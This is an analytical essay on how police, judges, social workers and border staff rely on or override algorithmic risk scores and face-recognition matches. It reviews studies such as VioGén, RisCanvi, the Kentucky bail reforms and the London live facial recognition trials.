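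The researchers had first interviewed officers to find out which location experienced police would expect to be right. Cash machine robbers, for instance, usually flee in fast cars by motorway, so most officers would go to the motorway entrance. The AI randomly recommended either the expected location or the other one. Some recommendations included a one-sentence explanation, such as that robbery suspects often flee by motorway.

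Officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7. The averages were:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice fitted professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias, and that they trust only advice that confirms what they already thought. They may be right about the bias, but "only" is too strong, because officers gave unexpected advice an average rating well above the midpoint of 4, and the estimated difference between the two kinds of advice was just 0.38 points.

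A sensible officer would also trust expected advice more. If she has good reason to think that robbers use the motorway, advice that matches her expectation is more likely to be right than advice that doesn't. She would be biased only if she discounted unexpected advice more than her knowledge justified. Nobody can tell whether the officers did this, because the experiment involved no real offenders and so neither location was correct.

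Officers who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow it, with odds about 28 per cent higher for each extra point of trust, but the article does not report how often officers followed advice that went against their judgement. Its published regression implies that they chose the recommended location in about 58 per cent of all vignettes. Officers who ignored the AI and usually preferred the expected location would have chosen the recommended one only 45 to 50 per cent of the time, so the advice probably changed some decisions. Some officers chose without advice, and comparing them with the others could have shown this directly. The researchers left that group out because it did not bear on their hypotheses.

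The explanations had no significant effect on trust. They seem to have raised it slightly when the advice was unexpected, though this could be chance. A useful explanation should raise trust in good advice and lower it in bad advice, so even a clear increase would not in itself have been an improvement. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared text, visual and mixed explanations of a predictive policing system, with retired police officers and lay people as users. The mixed explanations made the retired officers trust the system more but did not improve their decisions, and none of the three types helped people trust it appropriately.

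### Experiments with known outcomes

Researchers need cases with known outcomes to test whether people rely too much on a score. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, used the records of 500 American defendants whom courts had released before trial. They built a risk score similar to those that courts use and recruited 554 people online. Each person read profiles of 25 defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again. Only some participants saw the score.

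| | People without the score | People with the score | The score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward (1 minus the Brier score) | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False-positive rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The score helped, but people who saw it did worse than they would have done by copying it. Green and Chen measured its influence on the predictions about each defendant as:

*influence = (average prediction with the score − average prediction without it) ÷ (score − average prediction without it)*

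The score's influence would be 0.6 (12 ÷ 20) if people who didn't see it put a defendant's risk at 30 per cent, people who saw it put the risk at 42 per cent, and the score itself was 50 per cent. The actual average was 0.61. People gave the score more weight than their own judgement but should have given it even more, which counts as under-reliance here. They also judged their own skill poorly, since those who were more confident did worse.

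This experiment tests selective adherence better than the Dutch one, because both black and white defendants had high and low scores and a comparison group rated the same defendants without seeing the scores. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. These higher scores raised the predicted risk of black defendants by 7.5 percentage points and of white defendants by 6.3. The difference in influence was statistically significant, but the 1.2-point difference between the increases in predicted risk was significant in only one of two analyses.

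Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score in 30 per cent of their predictions about black defendants, against 22 per cent for white defendants. Race did not explain this difference once Green and Chen accounted for other characteristics. Participants raised their predictions for previous arrests and convictions, which black defendants had more of on average. The score already included these, so participants were counting them twice.

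None of these participants were judges. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) included some professionals among its participants. It studied a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, a tool that Catalonia's prison service has used since 2010 to assess inmates. In the real system, professionals complete 43 items about an inmate, and a team makes a decision based on those items and the tool's output.

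The study had 541 online participants and 68 people with relevant training, including data scientists, criminology students and 39 professionals recruited through Catalonia's Justice Department. Everyone assessed the risk of violent reoffending in the same 11 cases, which were based on real former inmates. Most participants made a prediction, saw the tool's prediction and could then revise their own, so the study measures reliance on the tool, not just agreement with it.

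Portela and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing would score 0.5. The trained participants improved from 0.64 to 0.71 after seeing the tool's predictions. Revised predictions were generally more accurate than first ones, but few comparisons with people who never saw the tool's predictions were statistically significant. In two of the three online rounds, that comparison group had only 17 people.

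Criminology students and prison professionals revised 37 per cent of their predictions, compared with about 26 per cent for online participants and 13 per cent for data scientists. The trained groups were small, and people who know RisCanvi may have good reason to trust it. Even so, it would be rash to assume that expertise makes officials ignore a score. The study's main results also do not separate revisions towards correct predictions from revisions towards wrong ones, so the overall gain could hide cases in which the tool misled people.

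In real hearings, a judge's own assessment can deserve more weight than a risk score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants at their first bail hearing. A fixed formula turns the score into a recommendation for cash bail or for release on a signature. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a comparison in which the recommendations had higher error and false-positive rates than judges deciding alone. A judge who relied on this score as much as Green and Chen's participants should have relied on theirs would have made more mistakes. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because nobody can observe what a defendant would have done if the judge had not imposed cash bail.

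### What vignettes leave out

In their first two studies, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc excluded anyone who finished the survey in under three minutes or failed an attention test. This is normal practice, but it removes the people most likely to resemble the tired or hurried officials who make decisions in a real agency. Parasuraman's volunteers missed far more failures when they had other work to do, so an experiment that gives participants no caseload may well understate how often officials defer to advice when they shouldn't.

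Vignettes are also too short for habits to form. The board members made one decision and the police officers at most three. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials may defer more after long experience of a reliable system. The RisCanvi study found a possible sign of this. Over just 11 cases, participants' first predictions moved closer to the tool's, even though they made them before seeing its prediction for each case. They may have been learning to assess risk better or learning to anticipate the tool. After a few years of using such a tool, an official might agree with nearly every score and sincerely believe that she had reached each conclusion herself.

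People can also respond less to warnings as they see more of them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from a bail trial to model judges whose response to a prediction depends on how many "high risk" predictions they have already seen. A judge with few jail places might act on the first "high risk" prediction of the day but have to discount the tenth. An experiment that shows each judge only a few of these predictions could therefore give a misleading estimate of what happens when every case has a score.

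Vignettes also simplify the evidence. *Man and machine* notes that participants in laboratory studies receive only information that is relevant to risk and consistent from case to case. In practice, a parole officer may be missing a file, and may also have less relevant information, such as a prisoner's rudeness to her or a letter from his mother.

Decisions in vignette experiments also have little or no real consequence. No teacher lost her job, and Green and Chen's participants could earn at most a two-dollar bonus for good predictions. Field experiments can measure what happens after real decisions. *Better Together?* (2025) reports one in child protection, where staff could see an algorithm's score for some referred children but not others. The algorithm predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, but the researchers also measured harm to the children. Harm is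 a better test of the score's value than whether staff agreed with it, because a worker can improve a child's safety by overriding a bad score.

Finally, participants had no superiors and would never have to justify an override. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) refers to reports of several cases in Catalonia in which prison staff lowered a high RisCanvi score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors then cited the original score to oppose parole. An official who expects this may decide that lowering the score is not worth the trouble. If she lowers it and the prisoner reoffends, the higher score will still be on file, along with her reasons for rejecting it.

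## How often do officials overrule a score in practice?

A high rate of agreement with a machine's advice does not by itself prove automation bias. Suppose a machine gives advice in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them, and officials override it 50 times. The agreement rate is 95 per cent whether or not the overrides are right. If all 50 correct errors, 50 errors remain. If only 5 do, and the other 45 replace right advice with a wrong decision, there are 140 errors, compared with 100 if officials had always followed the machine.

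An agreement rate is more useful alongside the machine's error rate. If the machine makes 100 errors and officials override it 50 times, at least 50 errors go uncorrected. If it makes only 20 errors, at least 30 of those 50 overrides reject correct advice. For most of the systems below, an agreement rate is easier to find than a matching error rate.

### A police score for partner violence

Spain's police have used the VioGén system since 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer enters the woman's answers to a set questionnaire, and the software assigns a level of risk that the man will attack her again. A woman at "medium" risk or above has a right to police protection, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

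The best-known statistic about VioGén is that officers leave its risk level unchanged 95 per cent of the time. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) treats this as a sign that officers are delegating their agency to the software. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, had no access to the system's data and took the figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) also dates it to 2014. VioGén has since added a separate scale for the risk of homicide, and *Datos estadísticos* (2026), the system's statistical bulletin for May, lists four risk levels instead of the earlier five. The rate at which officers agree with the system may therefore have risen or fallen since 2014.

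Eticas also goes from saying that 95 per cent of scores stay the same to saying that 95 per cent of officers choose not to change them. Suppose 100 officers each assess 20 women and change 100 of the 2,000 scores in total. Each officer may have changed one score, or five officers may have changed all of theirs and the other 95 none. In both cases 95 per cent of scores stay the same, but most officers always accept the score only in the second case.

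The figure is even harder to interpret because officers may raise the risk level but not lower it. If officers assessed 1,000 women and thought the software had put the risk too low for 50 of them and too high for 150, they could raise the level for the 50 but would have to leave it unchanged for the 150. The recorded agreement rate would be 95 per cent, although the officers agreed with only 80 per cent of the scores.

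There is a reasonable case for the rule. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, explains that VioGén's design allows many false positives to avoid leaving a woman in danger without protection. Protecting her places few restrictions on the man she has accused, so a needless "high" does him little harm. The same level would be a much weaker reason for a judge to restrict his freedom than for protecting her. Martínez Garay found no sign that judges were generally using the levels in this way, but warned that they might in future.

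It is also hard to tell which overrides were right. Suppose an officer raises a woman's risk rating from low to high, the police watch her attacker closely, and he never attacks her again. The officer may have overestimated the danger, or the protection may have worked. Martínez Garay found that VioGén predicts well at the bottom of the scale, where the great majority of women suffer no further attack, and less well at the top. But she notes that protection probably prevents some of the attacks that would have confirmed a high score.

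People notice VioGén's mistakes most when a woman dies. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the Spanish government has not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén works and has refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm. Homicide is rare even among women who report violence, and any system will miss some victims, so a death after a low score does not show that the officer should have raised the score. To judge that, an outside reviewer would need to compare the victims' files with those of women who gave similar answers and survived.

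Officers can also influence the risk level without overriding it, since they fill in the questionnaire. An officer who thinks a frightened woman is playing down the violence can press her on an item, or choose the answer that indicates more danger when hers is unclear. The software then gives a higher level, the officer accepts it, and the database records agreement. How often this happens is unknown, but the possibility means a low override rate does not prove that officers have stopped using their judgement.

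### Prisons, job centres and visa offices

Catalonia's RisCanvi, the prison tool described earlier, lets staff change a rating in either direction. Spanish press reports in 2021 said staff changed about 3 per cent of ratings. That figure covers only changes to ratings, and a prison board can accept a "high" rating and still allow a prisoner out on leave. Martínez Garay thinks those who run RisCanvi understand that high ratings include many false positives. They seem to use low ratings to relax a prisoner's conditions, but not to tighten conditions automatically when a rating is high. Prosecutors, by contrast, tend to give medium and high ratings great weight, even if the staff who accepted a rating never meant it to settle the matter.

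In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A computer calculated the profile from an interview, and staff could change it. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that staff changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases. Critics attributed the low rate to a lack of time, fear of superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government abandoned it the following year.

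Because staff overrode only 0.58 per cent of profiles, even a rough estimate of the computer's error rate helps show what share of its mistakes they could have corrected. If it put 5 per cent of people in the wrong profile, staff could have corrected at most about 12 per cent of the mistakes. If it put only 0.5 per cent in the wrong profile, they could have corrected all of them. Such a low error rate seems unlikely for a short interview about someone's prospects of finding work, but the override rate alone does not rule it out. Staff may also have found it easier to steer the interview towards the profile they wanted than to change the result afterwards.

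From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office's visa streaming tool sorted applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality, and the colour affected how closely staff examined them. Red did not mean "refuse", so granting a red application did not override the tool, which therefore has no override rate of this kind. The Home Office withdrew it after a legal challenge by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the campaign group Foxglove.

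Comparing refusal rates by colour would not show whether staff deferred to the tool. If staff refused half of red applications and 5 per cent of green ones, they might have been following the colours, or the tool might have been good at finding weak applications. Closer scrutiny could also have produced the difference, because an official who spends half an hour on a red file will find inconsistencies that she would have missed in five minutes on a green one. To separate these explanations, the Home Office could have given staff a random sample of files with the colours hidden and the same time to examine each.

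### Bail in Kentucky and sentencing in Virginia

Several researchers have studied what happens to decisions when an agency introduces a score. This comes closer to measuring the score's influence than counting how often officials agree with it, and the results give little support to the idea that judges simply follow it.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without a money bond the recommended default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, estimated that about nine in ten defendants would have been released without posting money if judges had followed the recommendations. In practice, fewer than a third of defendants were released this way. Judges changed how they set bail at first, but releases rose only a little, and the change faded as judges returned to their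 old habits.

Most of these overrides kept people in jail or made them pay to leave. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient default for black defendants than for comparable white ones. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that human discretion can increase racial disparities in pretrial detention. It is also an example of selective adherence in decisions with real consequences, since judges appear to have trusted the same reassuring score less when the defendant was black.

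"Comparable" here means similar in the recorded data. *Man and machine* points out that a judge can see things that a risk formula cannot capture, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but can also react to things that predict very little, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. Unrecorded differences in useful evidence could explain some of the racial gap. To explain all of it, that evidence would have to count against black defendants more often, even among people with the same scores and similar charges. Nobody has shown that it does, but court records cannot rule it out.

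In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a score to help identify people convicted of nonviolent felonies who could safely stay out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The tool did not bring the improvement in public safety that its designers had expected.

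The leniency towards young people shows why an override need not be a prediction. Young adults reoffend more often than older ones, so a formula that gives them higher scores may be correct. A judge can accept this and still think that a 19-year-old is less to blame for what he did or would suffer more from a year in prison. She then agrees with the estimate but rejects the action based on it. If she instead doubted the estimate merely because he reminded her of her nephew, she would be making a mistake about risk, though her sentence would be the same.

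*Man and machine* concludes that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions so far. Its review found that judges often overrode the scores, with little evidence on whether this helped. Lee and colleagues likewise note that giving judges the score in the bail trial of the Public Safety Assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. These results come mostly from American courts, where judges are unusually independent and are expected to use that independence. A junior border officer whose supervisor can see her referral rate may behave quite differently.

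Not all of these overrides should be counted as algorithm aversion, because judges have plenty of reason to doubt the tools. *Man and machine* cites a systematic review of six pretrial tools, whose accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 on the measure used in the RisCanvi study, where guessing scores 0.5. Many judges may well do worse than that, but a judge with good additional evidence could still improve on a tool's score.

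### When the score was wrong

The most direct evidence on whether staff catch a machine's mistakes comes from a fault in child protection software used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports concerns about a child, the software gives call-screening staff a score from 1 to 20, and the staff decide whether to investigate. For some time after its launch, the software miscalculated some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low.

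De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have produced. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. This means they were not following the scores blindly.

Unlike many officials, the staff could see much of the information that the software had miscalculated, so a family with a long history of referrals and a strangely low score might look odd to anyone who read the file. Staff would have been less likely to notice a problem if the records themselves were false, or if the tool had calculated correctly from data that were a poor measure of danger to the child. The study is therefore strong evidence that experienced staff can catch calculation errors while they work, but weaker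 evidence that they can catch errors in what an agency has chosen to measure.

A later study of Allegheny County, by Cheng and colleagues (2022), also found that human judgement reduced a racial disparity. It compared the decisions with those the algorithm alone would have made. According to Lee and colleagues, staff narrowed the gap in investigation rates between black and white children from 20 per cent to 9. Albright found the opposite among Kentucky judges, so any general claim about whether human discretion widens or narrows racial disparities is hard to defend. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that children were better protected, because staff could have achieved it by sparing black families needless investigations or by missing more children in danger.

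*From satisficing to artificing* (Snow, 2021) cites an evaluation in which 39 per cent of Allegheny practitioners did not refer cases for further assessment when the tool required it. Snow reasonably suggests that the evaluators should have considered algorithm aversion, because a tool that staff ignore will seem to have less effect than it could have. Those staff were averse in the sense of rejecting good advice only if the tool was right about their cases, and De-Arteaga and colleagues' results give some reason to think that staff had recognised bad advice at least some of the time.

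### Social workers' accounts of their own decisions

Snow interviewed 13 child welfare practitioners and took them through three short cases. They worked at four sites in the United States and the United Kingdom, which used three tools between them. Nine practitioners combined the tool's advice with their own judgement, five ignored it, and only one deferred to it, with two people counted in two groups. One of the nine said she would not take the tool's advice "as gospel". Another took a high score as a reason to look again at a case she had been about to close, though she did not necessarily change her mind.

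The five who ignored the tool tended to know little about how it worked. Some thought it could not use written case notes, although both AI tools did. They also wanted near-perfect accuracy from it, which they didn't expect of themselves. But one had a more specific complaint about out-of-date records. She had gone to a school to discuss a child the tool had flagged as high risk, and learned there that the child had died. Her distrust looks much more reasonable than that of a colleague who preferred to trust people.

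The one practitioner who deferred to the tool had said earlier in her interview that even five warning flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow described a child with five flags whom the practitioner had met and had no worries about, the practitioner said she would investigate immediately. Snow suspects this reflected caution about children more than faith in the tool, and found nobody who would ignore their own concerns about a child because of a low score.

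The contradiction gives reason to doubt the other answers too. People who say they weigh a score carefully may not do so when they are tired or rushed. Employers had also told some of these practitioners not to base decisions solely on the tool, which may have influenced their answers. Two of the four sites were not yet using their tools in everyday work, so practitioners there were describing what they expected to do. The interviews show that deference is not inevitable and are useful for learning why practitioners ignore a tool, but they cannot show how common deference is, even among social workers.

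Seven of the nine people who combined the tool with their own judgement still showed signs of bias, in Snow's assessment. In one of her cases, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from his poor school attendance, but a nearly identical boy the week before had turned out to be a victim of abuse. Several practitioners said the earlier case would make them more cautious. Snow classed this as recall bias, though she allowed that some of it might be a rational response to new evidence. If a tool has just missed abuse in one child, it is sensible to wonder whether it has done the same with a similar child. But one case should change an estimate only slightly, and some practitioners described feeling worried or "overly sensitive".

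### Workload, paperwork and blame

An official who agrees with a score often has nothing more to do, but one who disagrees may have to write a justification or find a supervisor. Suppose an official has 40 cases in an eight-hour day, or 12 minutes per case. An override that takes an extra 24 minutes uses up the time for two other cases. She will probably save her overrides for the scores she is surest are wrong and let the doubtful ones stand. In its summary in the AI Incident Database, Eticas claims that Spanish officers raise VioGén's risk level even less often when they feel overworked. In the audit itself, Eticas is more cautious, reporting the effect of workload only as something that some researchers suggest.

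Extra paperwork for overrides can be useful because it discourages careless ones, which can do as much damage as careless agreement. But agreement usually requires no explanation. If staff override 50 scores out of 1,000, an agency that asks for reasons only when they disagree will have no record of why they accepted the other 950.

Blame can produce agreement even from an official who doesn't trust the score at all. Consider a parole officer who has to decide whether to release a man. If she thinks only about the consequences for herself, she will release him when:

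*her estimate of the risk × blame if he does harm < cost to her of keeping him*

Suppose an official expects 2 units of trouble, mostly complaints and paperwork, if she keeps a man in prison, and 20 units of blame if she releases him and he hurts someone. She will release him if she puts that risk below 10 per cent. If a machine has labelled him "high risk", the blame rises to 60 units, because newspapers will ask why she ignored the warning, and her limit falls to 3.3 per cent. The label would therefore lead her to keep him in prison if she put his risk at 5 per cent, even though it hadn't changed her estimate.

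A low-risk score can protect her in the same way. If "low risk" on his file cut the blame to 10 units, she would release people with a risk of up to 20 per cent. Albright found evidence of this in later work on Kentucky, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Lenient recommendations made judges more lenient in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to the protection from blame that the recommendations gave judges if a released defendant committed a new crime.

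Following a score only partly protects officials from blame. A judge who releases a man who then kills someone still has to explain herself, while a man kept in jail for no good reason rarely appears in a newspaper. Fear of blame should therefore make officials follow high scores more readily than low ones, which fits how often Kentucky's judges overrode the lenient default. Virginia's judges do not fit this pattern, at least with young defendants, so officials with a firm view of what someone deserves can evidently resist the pressure. Those judges were also sentencing people already convicted of nonviolent crimes, which may have reduced the risk of blame.

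Officials can also exercise discretion without overruling a score. Brayne and Angèle Christin (2021), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, studied a large police department and a criminal court and found considerable resistance to predictive tools. Where staff adopted the tools, discretion tended to move to less visible parts of the organisation. An agency could record near-perfect agreement with its scores while officers decided informally whom to score.

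### The same applicant with two different scores

Ideally, a researcher would measure a score's influence on decisions by showing officials a high score and a low score for the same person and comparing the results, but deliberately giving people worse scores than they deserve would be unethical. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in the admissions office of a selective American university by using the fact that two equally good models often disagree about an individual.

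They built two models to predict whether an applicant would get in, using the same method but slightly different years of past admissions data. Each converted its prediction to a score from 1 to 10. The two models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score to show the admissions officers, who did not know which model it came from. No applicant received a score that the researchers had reason to think was less accurate.

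The researchers call the quantity they wanted to measure "algorithmic sensitivity":

*sensitivity = Pr(admission when the higher score is shown) − Pr(admission when the lower score is shown)*

They calculated it for the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed.

| | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% |
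| Second model gave the higher score | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% |

Combining the two rows gives a sensitivity of 0.42 percentage points, which is small enough to be due to chance. The effect did not consistently grow with the gap between the scores, and there was no clear effect among applicants whom at least one model had scored 9 or 10.

The models had learned from the university's past decisions, so a strong applicant would tend to get both a high score and a place, whether or not anyone looked at the score. Applicants with higher displayed scores were much more likely to get in. Without the random assignment, an inspector who saw only those figures might have reached the opposite conclusion and accused the admissions officers of following the scores.

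The result is only partly reassuring. About 4 per cent of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, and the margin of error allows for an effect of about 1 percentage point, so the higher score could have raised an applicant's chances by up to a quarter without the experiment clearly detecting it. Nearly half of the disagreements were also by a single point, and an officer can sensibly treat a 6 and a 7 alike.

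Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their admissions officers may have ignored the scores, or given them real weight while discounting small differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, without a recommendation or cut-off, and the officers also had essays and letters to read. A score would probably have more influence on a border officer who sees a red "8" and a suggested action and has two minutes to decide.

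A security agency could use the same design to measure how much scores influence its officers. It would need two models that had proved about equally accurate on its own travellers. For each traveller, the system would record both scores and show the officer one of them at random. The agency could then compare how often officers referred people to secondary inspection after seeing the higher or the lower score. Ordinary logs don't allow this comparison because the scores in them aren't randomly assigned.

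Travellers who score 7 on one model and 8 on the other would be especially informative, because the estimated risk differs only slightly between the two scores, but at this border an 8 turns the screen red. If officers referred 12 per cent of these travellers after seeing a 7 and 40 per cent after seeing an 8, the colour and the suggestion would probably account for most of the difference. That difference would be a better sign of undue reliance than any agreement rate.

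The agency would still have to decide how much influence was appropriate. Lee and colleagues treat the choice of model as an arbitrary influence on decisions, which is right from the applicant's point of view. But an officer who sees only one score, and knows that it is fairly accurate, should give it some weight. To tell whether she gives it too much, the agency would also need to search a random sample of travellers, including some with low scores.

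If officers normally refer 10 per cent of people, the test would need roughly 4,000 travellers in each group, all with two different scores, to detect a rise to 12 per cent. A large airport could reach that number fairly quickly, but a small detention service could not. The test could also harm travellers whose officers see the less favourable score. An unnecessary bag search may be acceptable for the sake of learning whether officers think for themselves, but an extra month in detention is much harder to justify. For detention, an agency could ask officers to reassess closed files with one score or the other. This would harm nobody, but the officers would not face the pressure of a queue or the fear of blame.

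## How do reviewers handle face matches and screening alarms?

Reviewers can in principle check a face match or a screening alarm independently, whereas a judge who doubts a risk score cannot look up whether the defendant will reoffend. An officer can compare the two photographs, and a baggage screener can have a colleague open the bag. The bag search is a much more reliable check because it shows what is in the bag. Comparing photographs only adds a second opinion, and the resemblance that misled the software may also mislead the officer.

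### Similarity scores and candidate lists

Face recognition software converts each face into a template, a long list of numbers, and calculates how alike two templates are. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

*similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)*

Here *a* and *b* are the two templates, treated as vectors, and identical templates score 1. The software reports a match for any pair that scores above a chosen threshold. As with a risk score, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

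A similarity score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, used a system that counted anything above 0.3 as a match. To make the scores easier to understand, they rescaled them so that the threshold fell at 0.5. A pair that originally scored 0.65 would then score 0.75, although the faces were no more alike. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) reports that a police database flagged Robert Dillon as a "93% match" for a suspect, which did not mean there was a 93 per cent chance that he was the suspect.

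At a passport desk, the software compares one face with one photograph. In a criminal investigation, it usually compares one face with a whole database and returns a list of the closest matches. It can fill that list even if the culprit isn't in the database. Every candidate is then wrong, as Dillon's lawyers point out in his lawsuit. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also contains more innocent people who look a lot like him.

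### How well people compare faces

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested Australian Passport Office staff on a version of their job. Each person saw an applicant's photograph above eight candidates, which commercial software had picked from more than a million passport photographs. They had 18 seconds to decide whether the applicant was among the eight and, if so, which one. Half of the 180 candidate lists contained an older photograph of the applicant.

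The 24 staff who reviewed such lists as part of their jobs were right 48.1 per cent of the time, about the same as the 48 untrained students and members of the public (47.6 per cent). Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, reached 69.1 per cent. They missed as many true matches as the others but picked the wrong person less often, which matters most for avoiding a wrongful arrest. It is unclear whether training made them better or people with a talent for the work became examiners. Years in the job made no difference among the reviewing staff or the examiners.

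The test was hard, since a third of the applicants were children and some of the photographs were about ten years apart. It also differed from the real job in how often a match appeared. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. Staff made about as many errors on lists without a match as on lists with one, so if they behaved the same way at work, they would wrongly suspect around 200 honest applicants for every fraudulent one. At work, they presumably learn to answer "no match" much more often than they did in the test, which would protect honest applicants but let more fraud through.

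Reviewers can also make mistakes when they see the person directly. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else.

### What a displayed verdict does

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, recruited 376 volunteers to judge 12 pairs of similar-looking faces. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels contained no information.

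| | Wrongly judged to be the same person | Correctly judged to be the same person |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out why the answers moved. The theory separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart (sensitivity, *d′*) from how much resemblance they require before they say "same" (the criterion, *c*):

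*d′ = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-positive rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(true-positive rate) + z(false-positive rate)]*

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity was 1.24 with the label "same person" and 1.38 with "different people", a difference that could be due to chance. The criterion was 0.05 with "same person" and 0.27 with "different people". So the volunteers apparently distinguished faces equally well with either label, but they needed less resemblance to judge that two faces matched when the label was "same person". A computer's label had almost exactly the same effect as a human's, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face than a computer's.

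The volunteers had no way of knowing that the labels were useless. Someone who thinks computers are usually right about faces should require less resemblance before accepting a computer's match. With a highly accurate system, a shift of eight percentage points in false positives would be far too small a response to its labels.

Mueller and colleagues asked Londoners to judge 160 pairs of faces, first alone and then with a score or verdict from face-matching software. Only 16 pairs showed two different people. The software was right about all 160, and participants knew it had been over 99.9 per cent accurate on similar tests. No participant got every pair right, so all of them would have done better by copying the software. Those who saw only a verdict were as accurate as those who saw the score, but they were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

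These seemingly opposite results are consistent, because people move towards the machine's answer by a moderate amount, which is too much when the machine is wrong and too little when it is nearly always right. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the algorithm's decision swayed people more when the faces were masked. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) found that people relied on automation more when they had to hurry. A hurried reviewer with a poor image has good reason to rely on accurate software, but she is also less likely to catch its mistakes.

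Those mistakes may be harder to spot in practice than in Howard's experiment. Mueller and colleagues cite research by Carragher and Hancock in which the face pairs that were difficult for a real algorithm tended to be difficult for people too. A human check adds less when the person and the algorithm are likely to fail on the same faces.

### Six police deployments in London

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex studied what police did with live matches on six days between June 2018 and February 2019 for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist, and the system alerted officers in a control room, often a van, to any similarity score of 0.55 or more. These officers compared the camera image with the watchlist photograph and decided whether the match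 was credible. If they judged it credible, officers on the street tried to stop the person and check their identity, using documents or a fingerprint scanner.

Adding up the alerts by location gives these figures:

| | Alerts | Rejected by officers | Person lost in the crowd | Stopped, wrong person | Stopped, right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho | 14 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
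| Romford | 23 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| All six days | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Eight of the 42 alerts, or 19 per cent, proved correct. The true figure may be higher, because nobody established the identity of the people whom officers rejected or lost. Officers were supposed to accept a match only "on the balance of probability", meaning it was more likely right than wrong. By that standard they accepted too many matches, because only 8 of the 22 people they stopped were the right person.

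At Stratford, officers accepted every alert, and all of them were wrong. They first rejected an alert midway through the third day, and often rejected them after that. Unlike a border officer who lets a smuggler through, they learned within minutes when an alert they had accepted was wrong, so experience plausibly made them more sceptical. But their scepticism did not simply keep growing, since at Romford they rejected only about a third of the alerts.

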